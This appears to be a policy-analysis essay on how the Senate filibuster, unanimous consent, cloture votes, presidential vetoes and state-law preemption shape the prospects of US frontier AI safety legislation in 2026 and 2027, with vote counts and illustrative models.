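Determined opponents can slow a bill down even when they are sure to lose. If supporters file their first cloture petition on a Monday, the Senate votes on it on Wednesday, and the 30 hours of further debate run out on Thursday. A second petition that evening leads to a vote the following Monday, and the bill passes on Tuesday, eight days after the start. The Senate can do little else in the meantime, so a bill with 60 supporters also needs a majority leader willing to spend a week on it. In September 2026 John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, said he didn't expect a vote on AI, partly because of other priorities and a lack of time.

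### What an objection and a failed cloture vote reveal

Unanimous consent avoids the delay. A senator asks the Senate to pass a bill without a recorded vote, and the bill passes unless another senator objects. The Senate handles most of its uncontroversial business this way. If a senator does object, the majority leader can still bring the bill up by the slower route.

An objection to a unanimous consent request is poor evidence of how much support a bill has, because it shows only that at least one senator opposed passing the bill that day. Fifty colleagues may have agreed with the objector and stayed silent, or none may have agreed. A failed cloture vote is much more informative, because the clerk records how each senator voted and the total shows how many votes short of 60 the sponsors were.

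A bill on data centres failed in both ways within two weeks in September 2026. It would have told state regulators to consider making data centres and other large users pay for the power grid upgrades they cause. The House passed it by 417 to 3. The next day, 17 September, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass it. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected because the bill left states free to reject the new standards. He then asked for consent to pass his own mandatory version, and Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected (Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026)). At that point, the objections showed only that each version had at least one opponent.

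Thune then called a vote, and on 30 September the Senate voted 57 to 43 for cloture on the motion to proceed, three short of the 60 required, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Four Democrats voted yes: Klobuchar, Maggie Hassan, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. Republicans held 53 seats, so all of them must have voted yes too. They needed seven Democrats, according to Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate as lawmakers take final votes* (2026). The failed vote kept the Senate from debating a bill that almost every voting member of the House had supported.

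In the spatial model, senators who want strict duties on data centres should prefer a weak law to none, but most of those who wanted a mandatory rule voted to block the voluntary one. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless". Thune said Democrats wanted to deny Republicans a win before an election. That seems partly right, since Husted was in a close race against Sherrod Brown, whose advertisements called him the "face of data centers", and the bill might have helped him. But Democrats also had a policy reason to wait. A weak law can use up the public pressure that would otherwise produce a stronger one, much as a modest first law makes a governor less willing to sign a second.

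Waiting partly worked, because five weeks later Brown beat Husted and Democrats won the Senate. They can now bring up a mandatory bill, although they will need Republican votes to pass it. Similarly, a sponsor who weakens an AI safety bill to attract the 60th senator may lose some of the first 40, if those senators think they can get a better bill by holding out.

### The safety bills blocked in September 2026

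Senators asked for unanimous consent on two frontier AI safety bills that same month, and both requests failed. The requests followed public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI that their companies' products could threaten human survival.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked first, on 16 September. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down, and would have let the company, not the government, decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes him asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, which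 Kennedy rejected because it would cause more delay.

Paul's question is a good objection if the mandate is open-ended. A sponsor could answer it with a narrower definition, such as the computing threshold that SB 1047 used for its shutdown requirement. The next day Paul also objected to the procedure, saying it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry on the floor in one day. That is a good argument against passing a bill by unanimous consent, but it doesn't apply to a bill that gets a week of debate and a vote.

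Paul's objection shows only that he opposed the bill. Kennedy's account of his party is better evidence of how the bill would have done in a vote. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything that I can say," he told Fox News (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Sponsors normally exaggerate their support, so this admission suggests that many other Republicans also opposed the bill.

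Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for consent on 29 September to pass a broader bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. The bill also required them to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. California's SB 53 is stricter on ordinary incidents, which developers must normally report within 15 days, but Warner's requirement of access before release went well beyond anything in SB 53.

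Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also said that federal standards had to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws, and that Congress shouldn't legislate hastily or without both parties. Warner's co-sponsor, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, had argued that companies preparing enormous share offerings couldn't be trusted to regulate themselves. Warner said every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act.

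Warner's and Kennedy's remarks can both be true, because a senator can believe that Congress should act on AI and still oppose every bill written so far. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner promised to keep pushing his.

No frontier AI safety bill appears to have had a cloture vote. In mid-September, Roll Call reported that the bipartisan safety measures then before Congress lacked enough support to reach the floor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, likewise found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Josh Hawley's safety bill, or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. The two bills that did reach the floor later that month came up by unanimous consent, and the Senate then left for the election campaign. The closest test was the July 2025 vote to strip a moratorium on state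 AI laws from a budget bill, but that vote concerned who should regulate AI, not what developers must do.

This makes forecasting much harder than it was for SB 1047, where sponsors had a roll call and could name the members whose votes they lacked. Nobody has a comparable list for the Senate. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. Even a defeat would help sponsors by showing which senators they still had to persuade.

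### The talks between Cruz and Klobuchar

The most serious attempt to write a bill that could win 60 votes was a negotiation between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune. Cruz controlled the committee, Thune controlled the floor, and Klobuchar could bring Democratic votes. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

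The negotiators published no text, but Senate aides and a lobbyist described the draft to Reuters, and Stan summarises their account. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

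On paper this was stricter than SB 53 or the final RAISE Act, neither of which prohibits releasing an unsafe model. Cruz complained that Warner's bill gave the government too much authority, yet he was himself in talks over a bill that would let the government stop a release. The two men were therefore closer than the objection on 29 September suggested. They differed mostly over who would judge a model's safety and what would happen to state laws.

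Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, but the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks. She opposed a light-touch approach and opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak. Her concerns were public within a day of the first optimistic reports, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

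The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told Everett and Gold, and he said any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the election and the start of the new Congress. He objected to Warner's bill later the same day.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills at the start of December: the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and two House proposals, Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval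 before releasing any advanced model.

None of the three would preempt stronger state laws. A September version of Trahan's bill, written with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Democrats are about to take over the Senate, and dropping preemption makes a bill easier for them to support, but it also removes the provision that Cruz has said a federal standard must contain. Any of these bills that hasn't become law by 3 January 2027 dies with the present Congress, and its sponsor has to introduce it again.

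### Counting to 60 in January 2027

Before the election, Democrats held 47 seats, including two independents who caucus with them. On election night, Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026) projected that they would have at least 51. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) names six Republican seats that Democrats won, in Iowa, Kansas, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. If Democrats lost none of their own seats, they will have 53.

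With 51 Democratic seats, a bill that every Democrat supports needs nine Republicans to end a filibuster. With 53 it needs seven. Several Republicans have said that they want some kind of law or standard on AI safety:

| Republican | What he has asked for | In the Senate in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Missouri | Mandatory testing before release, a federal testing programme, and liability for AI companies | Yes |
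| John Kennedy, Louisiana | A shutdown switch that the developer controls | Yes |
| Ted Cruz, Texas | A law on catastrophic risks, with independent judges and preemption of state laws | Yes |
| John Thune, South Dakota | The bill he was negotiating with Cruz and Klobuchar | Yes |
| Thom Tillis, North Carolina | Standards that the industry writes first, with certification, some of which Congress could make law | No, retiring |

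Hawley is the closest to the Democrats' position. His bill with Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to be sure it continued. Jerry Moran of Kansas also belongs on the list. In December 2024 he joined Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, and three members of the Democratic caucus in sponsoring a bill that would have had a federal office review the most advanced models for extreme risks.

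Without Tillis, there are five Republicans, which leaves a bill two votes short of 60 if Democrats have 53 seats and four short if they have 51. Even this count overstates the likely support, because the five want different things. Kennedy's support for a shutdown switch is weak evidence of how he would vote on a licensing system, and Cruz has already blocked one Democratic bill.

A seat gained by Democrats brings a bill closer to 60 votes only if the Republican who held it, or would have won it, was likely to vote no. Roy Cooper, a Democrat, won the seat Tillis retired from, so sponsors need one fewer Republican vote. But if Tillis would have voted for the bill, they have also lost a Republican supporter, and the total is unchanged.

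If the new seats come from opponents, they allow a stricter bill. Suppose that having no federal law counts as a strictness of 0, and that the seventh most favourable Republican's ideal is 3 and the ninth's is 2. As with a governor, each will accept a bill up to twice as strict as their ideal, so the seventh will accept up to 6 and the ninth only up to 4. These numbers are invented, but they show that two seats can matter a good deal for a bill's contents even when both parties know that some bill will pass.

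The count also assumes that no Democrat votes no, and preemption makes that doubtful. If a bill loses some Democrats and gains some Republicans, it gets past a filibuster when

Democratic seats − Democrats lost + Republicans gained ≥ 60

With 53 Democratic seats, a bill whose preemption clause attracted 15 Republicans but drove away nine Democrats would still fail, with 59 votes. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee in January, so her objections to a weak federal standard will matter more than they did in September, when Cruz could negotiate without her. A sponsor might do better to preempt only the state rules that duplicate the federal ones, which could satisfy some Republicans while losing fewer Democrats.

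Winning seven to nine Republican votes is possible. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) notes that Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Democrats then had 50 seats and needed ten Republican votes each time. On final passage they got 19, 17 and 15, respectively.

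The comparison makes an AI bill's prospects look better than they are, though. The president wanted all three of those laws, and Mitch McConnell, who led the Senate Republicans, voted for them. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", so a Republican who votes for a strict safety law in 2027 will be defying a president of the same party. The one hint of flexibility is the statement Trump signed with technology executives on 29 September, which said it might make sense, over time, to put their voluntary safety steps into law. A bill that did little more than that could probably win nine Republican votes, but it is much less clear that Warner's or Schiff's could.

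A disaster could change the vote count faster than bargaining. Schatz told reporters that if a catastrophic event involving AI happened before the election, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it. Sponsors can't predict such an event, but they can have a bill ready that both parties have already negotiated.

### Whether the Senate will keep the rule

A Senate majority can set a precedent to avoid the two-thirds vote that a formal rule change needs. A senator claims that a simple majority is enough for cloture, the presiding officer rules against the claim because it contradicts Rule XXII, and the majority votes to overturn the ruling. Democrats did this in 2013 for most nominations, and Republicans did it in 2017 for Supreme Court justices. In the autumn of 2025, Republicans used the same method to let the Senate confirm lower-ranking nominees in large groups.

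None of these changes affected bills. During the government shutdown that autumn, Trump urged Republicans to abolish the filibuster altogether, and Thune refused. The 60-vote rule was still in force at the end of September 2026, when the data centre bill failed with 57 votes.

From January, Democrats will decide whether to change the 60-vote threshold. They tried to exempt voting rights bills from it in January 2022 and lost 48 to 52 because Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, who have both since left the Senate, voted with the Republicans. Vice President JD Vance would presumably break a tie against any change, so Democrats would need 51 votes of their own, which allows no defections if they hold 51 seats and two if they hold 53.

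Even if Democrats had the votes to abolish the filibuster, they would gain little from doing so before 2029. A bill that passed with only Democratic support would go to a president who has promised to veto their agenda, and they would be far short of the votes to override him. Forcing him to veto popular bills in public would have some value before a presidential election, but abolishing the filibuster would also let the next Republican majority pass laws with 51 votes. Sponsors of an AI safety bill should therefore plan on needing 60 votes.

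### The case for and against the filibuster

Defenders of the filibuster argue that it produces lasting laws. A bill with 60 votes nearly always has support from both parties, so the next majority has less reason to repeal it, and repeal would also need 60 votes. This is an advantage for AI safety because a developer that expects a law to be repealed after the next election has little reason to build its testing and security around it.

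The 60-vote rule also slows the Senate down, and Paul and Cruz both warned in September against regulating AI in haste. This is a weaker argument for the rule than it sounds, because the Senate could guarantee weeks of debate and still decide by simple majority, without giving the minority a veto.

Critics of the filibuster object that it lets a minority of senators veto legislation. The 21 least populous states have about 11 percent of the country's people and elect 42 senators, enough to block a bill that needs 60 votes. Such a coalition is unlikely, because small states don't vote together, but the senators who block a bill can easily represent a minority of voters. The filibuster also favours existing law, which may be tolerable when the subject changes slowly. The risks from AI can grow a great deal while the law stays the same, so failing to agree on a bill has greater consequences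 each year.

The 60-vote threshold also makes it hard for voters to tell who is responsible when a bill fails. A majority can bring up a bill that it expects to fail and blame the minority, much as Congress sometimes sends a president a bill to provoke a veto. On the day the data centre bill failed, Schumer called it a "hollow messaging bill" and Thune accused Democrats of obstruction. The Associated Press reports that another bill Thune brought up, to bar members of Congress from buying individual stocks, also fell short of 60 votes. It included voter identification rules that Democrats called a poison pill. Under majority rule, the majority party would have had to pass these bills or explain why it hadn't.

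Whether the 60-vote rule helps or hinders supporters of frontier AI safety depends on which laws already exist. While there is no federal law, the rule mostly hinders them in Congress, although it also makes it harder for Congress to replace state laws with something weaker. If they pass a strong federal law, the rule will start to help them, because anyone who wants to weaken that law will also need 60 votes.

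## Counting the president's veto under a divided government from January 2027

Until January 2029, Donald Trump can veto any federal AI safety bill that gets past a filibuster. From January 2027 he will face a Congress fully controlled by the other party, which no president has faced since Barack Obama's last two years in office, according to *Democrats Win Senate Control in a Major Blow to Trump* (Elliott, 2026). Democrats will decide which bills come to a vote, but overriding a veto will take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

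### Regular vetoes and pocket vetoes

Congress can try to override a regular veto, in which the president returns the bill with his objections, but not a pocket veto, in which an unsigned bill dies because Congress has adjourned. After a pocket veto, the sponsors have to introduce a new bill and Congress has to pass it.

Presidents and Congress have disagreed about which adjournments allow a pocket veto. In modern practice, officers of both chambers accept veto messages during recesses, so a president can use a pocket veto only after a Congress's final adjournment. For the Congress that starts in January 2027, that risk comes at the end of 2028. Even if both chambers stayed in session until their term ended on 3 January 2029, a bill would have to reach Trump by 21 December to be safe from a pocket veto, and earlier to leave time for an override vote.

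### How often Congress overrides

Congress has overridden 112 of the 1,533 regular vetoes since 1789, or 7.3 percent, and about 8 percent of those since 1989. Including the 1,066 pocket vetoes lowers the overall rate to about 4.3 percent. The U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump* gives a total of 2,597 vetoes, but it omits two that Trump issued in December 2025, which bring the total to 2,599.

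The best historical comparison is with the Congress elected in 1990. Democrats won 267 House seats that year, the last time either party won a majority as large as the coming one, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). They also held 56 Senate seats, the same number as they will have in 2027. Yet Congress overrode only one of the 29 regular vetoes President George H. W. Bush issued in his four years in office. It did so in October 1992, on a bill to regulate cable television prices, by 74 to 25 in the Senate and 308 to 114 in the House. A few days earlier, the Senate had voted to override his second veto of family leave, but the override failed in the House.

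The cable vote shows that Congress can override a president to regulate a powerful industry. But cable prices appeared on most households' monthly bills, and members voted a month before an election. George W. Bush lost four of his 12 vetoes, all after Democrats took Congress in 2007 with much smaller majorities than they will have in 2027. Those four bills funded water projects, farm support and Medicare, which nearly every member's constituents wanted, while an AI safety bill offers no such money.

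### The seats in January 2027

On election night Democrats were sure of only 51 Senate seats, 16 short of the 67 needed to override a veto if every senator votes. The Associated Press called the last race, in Alaska, on 17 November, which brought the Democratic caucus to 56 (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). In the House, Democrats had won 260 seats as of 4 December, with two races still uncalled.

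| | Democratic seats | Votes needed if Trump signs | Republicans needed | Votes needed to override | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 260 to 262 | 218 | None | 290 | 28 to 30 |
| Senate | 56 | 60 | 4 | 67 | 11 |

*These figures assume that every member votes and that no Democrat votes no.*

The filibuster is a smaller obstacle under the final count than it looked on election night, when sponsors seemed to need seven to nine Republicans. Five returning Republican senators have backed some kind of AI safety law or standard. If a single bill could attract all five, it would have 61 votes, enough for cloture but six short of overriding a veto.

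An override is harder in the Senate, where Democrats need a quarter of the 44 Republicans, than in the House, where they need only about a sixth. Democrats also lose much of the freedom of a large majority when they need an override. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that in a narrow majority small groups can "wield a lot of influence". With 260 Democrats in the House, 43 would have to defect to defeat an ordinary bill. On an override, a Republican has to replace each Democrat who defects, so even a small group can again demand changes before the bill passes.

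### The two vetoes of December 2025

Trump's first two vetoes of his second term show how Republicans behave when he rejects a bill they have supported. One bill eased payments for a water pipeline in Colorado, and the other expanded the land reserved for the Miccosukee Tribe in the Florida Everglades. Both bills had passed the House and Senate unanimously, according to NOTUS's *Dozens Of House Republicans Break With Trump*.

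The House failed to override either veto on 8 January 2026. Axios' *House Republicans vote to sustain Trump vetoes* (2026) gives the results as 248 to 177 on the pipeline and 236 to 188 on the tribe's land, which were 36 and 47 votes short of two-thirds of those voting. Only 35 Republicans voted to override the first veto and about two dozen the second. Most Republicans sided with Trump even though their leaders hadn't told them how to vote.

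Assuming every Democrat who voted supported the overrides, about 17 percent of voting Republicans defied Trump on the pipeline and 11 percent on the tribe's land. If 17 percent of Republicans defected in 2027, an override would come within a vote or so of the 290 needed in the House. At 11 percent, it would fall eight to ten votes short. Even the higher rate would fail in the Senate, where it would yield seven of the 44 Republicans and sponsors would need 11.

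These rates may not apply to an AI bill. Newsday reported that Republicans had little to gain from fighting the president in an election year over bills with little national significance. A law against catastrophic risks would matter more to its supporters, and 2027 is not a federal election year. But some AI companies would probably lobby hard for a veto, whereas nobody had organised a national campaign against a Colorado pipeline. The Republicans who survived the 2026 elections also tend to come from safer seats, where a primary challenger backed by Trump is a greater threat than a Democrat.

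The vetoes also show that wide support doesn't protect a bill from Trump. His message on the Florida bill, *Congressional Bill H.R. 504 Vetoed* (Trump, 2025), objected to the cost and invoked his immigration policy. The tribe had opposed a migrant detention centre that his administration wanted in the Everglades. Axios' *Trump's first vetoes of second term reject bipartisan bills* (2025) reports that Representative Lauren Boebert, a Colorado Republican and Trump ally, hoped the pipeline veto had nothing to do with "political retaliation". If it was retaliation, Trump may care less about what an AI bill contains than about who sponsors it.

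Congress overrode one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, his veto of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2021. But by then he had lost the 2020 election, and members of his party had less to fear from him.

### Which threshold decides the outcome

A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate if Trump would sign it. If he opposes it, it needs 67 to override his veto, so the 60-vote rule no longer decides whether it becomes law.

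He may also be willing to sign a weak bill and not a strong one. Suppose again that having no federal law counts as a strictness of 0, and that each person accepts a bill up to twice as strict as their ideal. Let F be the strictest bill that the 60th senator accepts and P the strictest that the president accepts. Let V be the strictest bill that both the 67th senator and the 290th representative accept. If the Democratic majority wants something stricter than any of these, the strictest bill that can become law is

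min(F, max(P, V))

To see how this works, give the 60th senator an ideal of 4, the 67th an ideal of 1.5 and the 290th representative an ideal of 2. Then F is 8, and V is 3 because the 67th senator is harder to satisfy than the 290th representative. The result depends on the president:

| President's ideal | Strictest bill he accepts (P) | Strictest possible law | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
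| 1 | 2 | 3 | 67th senator |
| 2.5 | 5 | 5 | President |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 60th senator |

With a hostile president, sponsors can still pass a law with a strictness of 3 over his veto, but only by weakening the bill until 11 Republican senators will vote to override. With a cooperative president, they could pass a law more than twice as strict. These numbers are invented, and the January votes suggest that V is lower in practice than support for a bill before a veto would imply.

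### What Trump might sign

Before the elections, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Taken literally, the threat covers every Democratic bill, though he didn't direct it at a particular AI bill. Giella thinks Trump may have to reconsider on AI because it is one of the few subjects with support in both parties. Legislators also have reason to discount veto threats in general, because a president open to compromise gains by sounding as if he isn't.

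His policies are better evidence, and they favour voluntary measures. His executive order of June 2026 disclaims any licensing requirement for AI models. The White House accord that he and technology executives signed on 29 September consists of voluntary commitments, although it allows that Congress might eventually put them into law. A bill putting those commitments into law would probably have the best chance of being signed. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has a much worse chance because it would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, which amounts to licensing.

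Public pressure could persuade Trump not to veto a safety bill. In November, outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN increased concern about AI and cyberattacks, though the administration insists that the outages were unconnected. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for regulation, told Giella that 81 percent of voters in its polling wanted candidates who support AI safety. That figure deserves some discount, because it comes from an advocacy group and the question didn't ask voters to weigh safety against anything else. Trump also has an economic reason to resist a bill. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the elections, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith 2026) connects the loss with the expected change in AI policy. If he fears a further fall, he may see a strict law as a risk to the economy.

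### The House plans and the price of a signature

The two House proposals of November 2026, Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep or pass stronger ones. A developer would have to satisfy the federal regulator and also report incidents to New York within 72 hours.

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already accepted preemption in a June draft with Jay Obernolte. Like their September version, it would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the June draft would also have extended a 2015 cyberattack information-sharing law through fiscal 2035. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about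 the dangers of advanced AI.

Preemption of state AI laws is the concession Trump is most likely to demand in exchange for his signature. He ordered federal agencies to challenge those laws in December 2025, but six months later more states were regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Congress can enact the preemption that his order didn't achieve. Senator Ted Cruz also wants preemption, so including it could bring some of the Republican votes needed for cloture. Trump could also ask for lower penalties, no power to block a release, or concessions on something unrelated to AI.

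Democrats' drafts and objections are the clearest guide to whether they would accept preemption of state AI laws. Trahan's June draft suggests that some would accept it if it expired. Senator Maria Cantwell objected to preemption under a weak federal standard, which leaves room for a deal over a strong one. But the November proposals drop preemption. This may be an opening position, since Democrats now control the agenda and have no reason to concede the point before Trump asks for it. They may also have changed their minds, because if they expect to write federal law from a stronger position in 2029, they have less reason to give up state laws now.

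If preemption did win Trump's consent, Democrats would need seven fewer Republican senators and no Republican representatives. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what the federal law requires. If it is weaker than the state laws it displaces, developers in those states will have lighter duties than before. It must be at least as strict as those laws to preserve existing protection, and stricter still to make up for the stronger laws that states might otherwise have passed.

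Enforcement matters as much as a law's text. Both House proposals, like Schiff's bill, put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary works for Trump. Trump could sign a strict law and have his appointees enforce it lightly until January 2029, while preemption stopped states from enforcing their own rules. Sponsors could reduce this risk by delaying preemption until the regulator is testing models, or by letting states enforce the federal standard.

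An expiry date would limit the damage if the bargain went wrong. A three-year preemption clause signed into law in mid-2027 would expire in mid-2030, about 18 months into the next president's term. Without a deal, Democrats would probably have to wait until 2029 for a president willing to sign a stronger bill, and they might not get one even then.

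## How the same rules have protected state AI laws from federal preemption

A bill to preempt state AI laws faces the same obstacles in Congress as a safety bill, including the Senate's 60-vote rule. Before any state had a frontier AI safety law, these obstacles helped companies that wanted no regulation. Now that California has SB 53 and New York has the RAISE Act, 41 senators can protect both laws by refusing to end debate on a preemption bill.

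Supporters of federal preemption had advantages in 2025 and 2026 that sponsors of safety bills lacked. Trump wanted to sign a preemption law, and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. Supporters still failed to pass one, and an executive order achieved little of what they wanted.

| Attempt | Votes needed in the Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, 2025 | Simple majority | The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 |
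| Preemption in the defence bill, late 2025 | 60 | Republican leaders left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None | Agencies can sue states, but the order repeals no state law |
| Stand-alone bills, 2026 | 60 | None has become law |

### Why supporters used a budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI laws in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. A year later, House Republicans put a version in their main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules in their place. The House passed the bill by one vote in May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said about two weeks later that she hadn't known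 the 940-page bill contained the moratorium.

Senate Republicans had 53 seats, seven short of the number needed to end a filibuster. They could still pass a budget bill by simple majority through reconciliation, which limits debate and so prevents a filibuster. To stop the majority from putting its other priorities into such bills, the Byrd rule excludes provisions that don't affect federal spending or revenue, or affect them only as a side effect of some other policy. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply. A provision that doesn't comply needs 60 votes to stay in the bill.

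Even large spending provisions can fail this test. In a later Republican bill, provisions giving immigration agencies nearly $70 billion would have needed 60 votes, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *Senate Parliamentarian Advises Byrd Rule Violations*.

A ban on state AI laws has little to do with the federal budget, and the House version would probably have broken the rule, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). So in June, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States would have to suspend their AI laws to receive grants from a $42.45 billion broadband programme, to which the bill added $500 million.

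The parliamentarian accepted this version on 21 June, but reopened the question after Democrats argued that the text put the whole $42.45 billion at risk. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reports that her second ruling allowed the moratorium as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. Cruz revised the wording, but Arnold and Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI thought a court would most likely still read it as covering all the money.

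If the condition applied only to the new money, it was much weaker than the House's ban. Divided equally, $500 million is $10 million per state, and California or New York could have refused that and kept its laws. The pressure would have been greater if the whole programme was at stake, especially in poorer states. Obsolete calculates that Montana's share of the existing programme equals 22 percent of its state budget, while New York's equals 0.3 percent. Cruz's changes to satisfy the Byrd rule had made the moratorium easiest to avoid for the two states that were closest to passing frontier AI safety laws.

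The link to broadband also created new opponents. Advocacy groups warned rural states that they could lose internet funding, and Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concludes that Cruz's solution backfired.

### The failed compromise

Democrats were likely to oppose the moratorium unanimously, so an amendment to remove it needed four Republican votes. With only three, the vote would have been 50 to 50 and the moratorium would have stayed in the bill.

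Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most prominent Republican opponent. She wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of musicians' voices. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul reportedly signed her letter asking Majority Leader John Thune to drop the moratorium. According to Inside Privacy, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also opposed it.

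On 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and the use of a person's likeness. Blackburn accepted partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. But the exemptions wouldn't cover a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That night the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis arguing that the text might not protect the laws she cared about.

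The next day Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, used his show to urge listeners to call their senators. His ally Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, said that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, gives these efforts most of the credit for the result, although Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. By that evening Blackburn had left the deal and proposed an amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the moratorium completely.

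Blackburn, Hawley and Paul sided with the Democrats, which by Nguyen's count split the Senate 50 to 50. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, then joined them, giving the amendment a majority. Lobbyists hoped Trump would publicly endorse the compromise and bring Republicans back, but he stayed silent. Soon after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. It then passed the rest of the budget bill by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

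### How many Republicans were firmly opposed

The 99 votes included Cruz's own, so a vote to remove the moratorium didn't mean a senator opposed it. Once the amendment had 51 supporters, anyone who voted no would have been siding against many Republican governors without saving the moratorium. Cruz proposed adopting the amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions, but Blackburn asked for a roll call, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

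Republicans also had a reason to drop the moratorium even if they liked it. Greene had promised to vote against the whole budget bill if it returned to the House with the moratorium in it. The House passed the final version by 218 to 214, so two more Republican defections would have defeated Trump's main domestic bill.

Thom Tillis, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. According to Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, he was voting against all amendments on principle, so his vote is weak evidence that he supported the moratorium.

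Reports from before the collapse give a better estimate of Republican opposition. Andrews counts four Republican senators who openly opposed the moratorium from the start in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. On the last evening, a reporter quoted by Mowshowitz expected three Republicans to vote against it. Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Collins had all committed to opposing it by the time of the vote. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also lists Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the rebels. Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had expressed concerns, which did not commit them to voting no.

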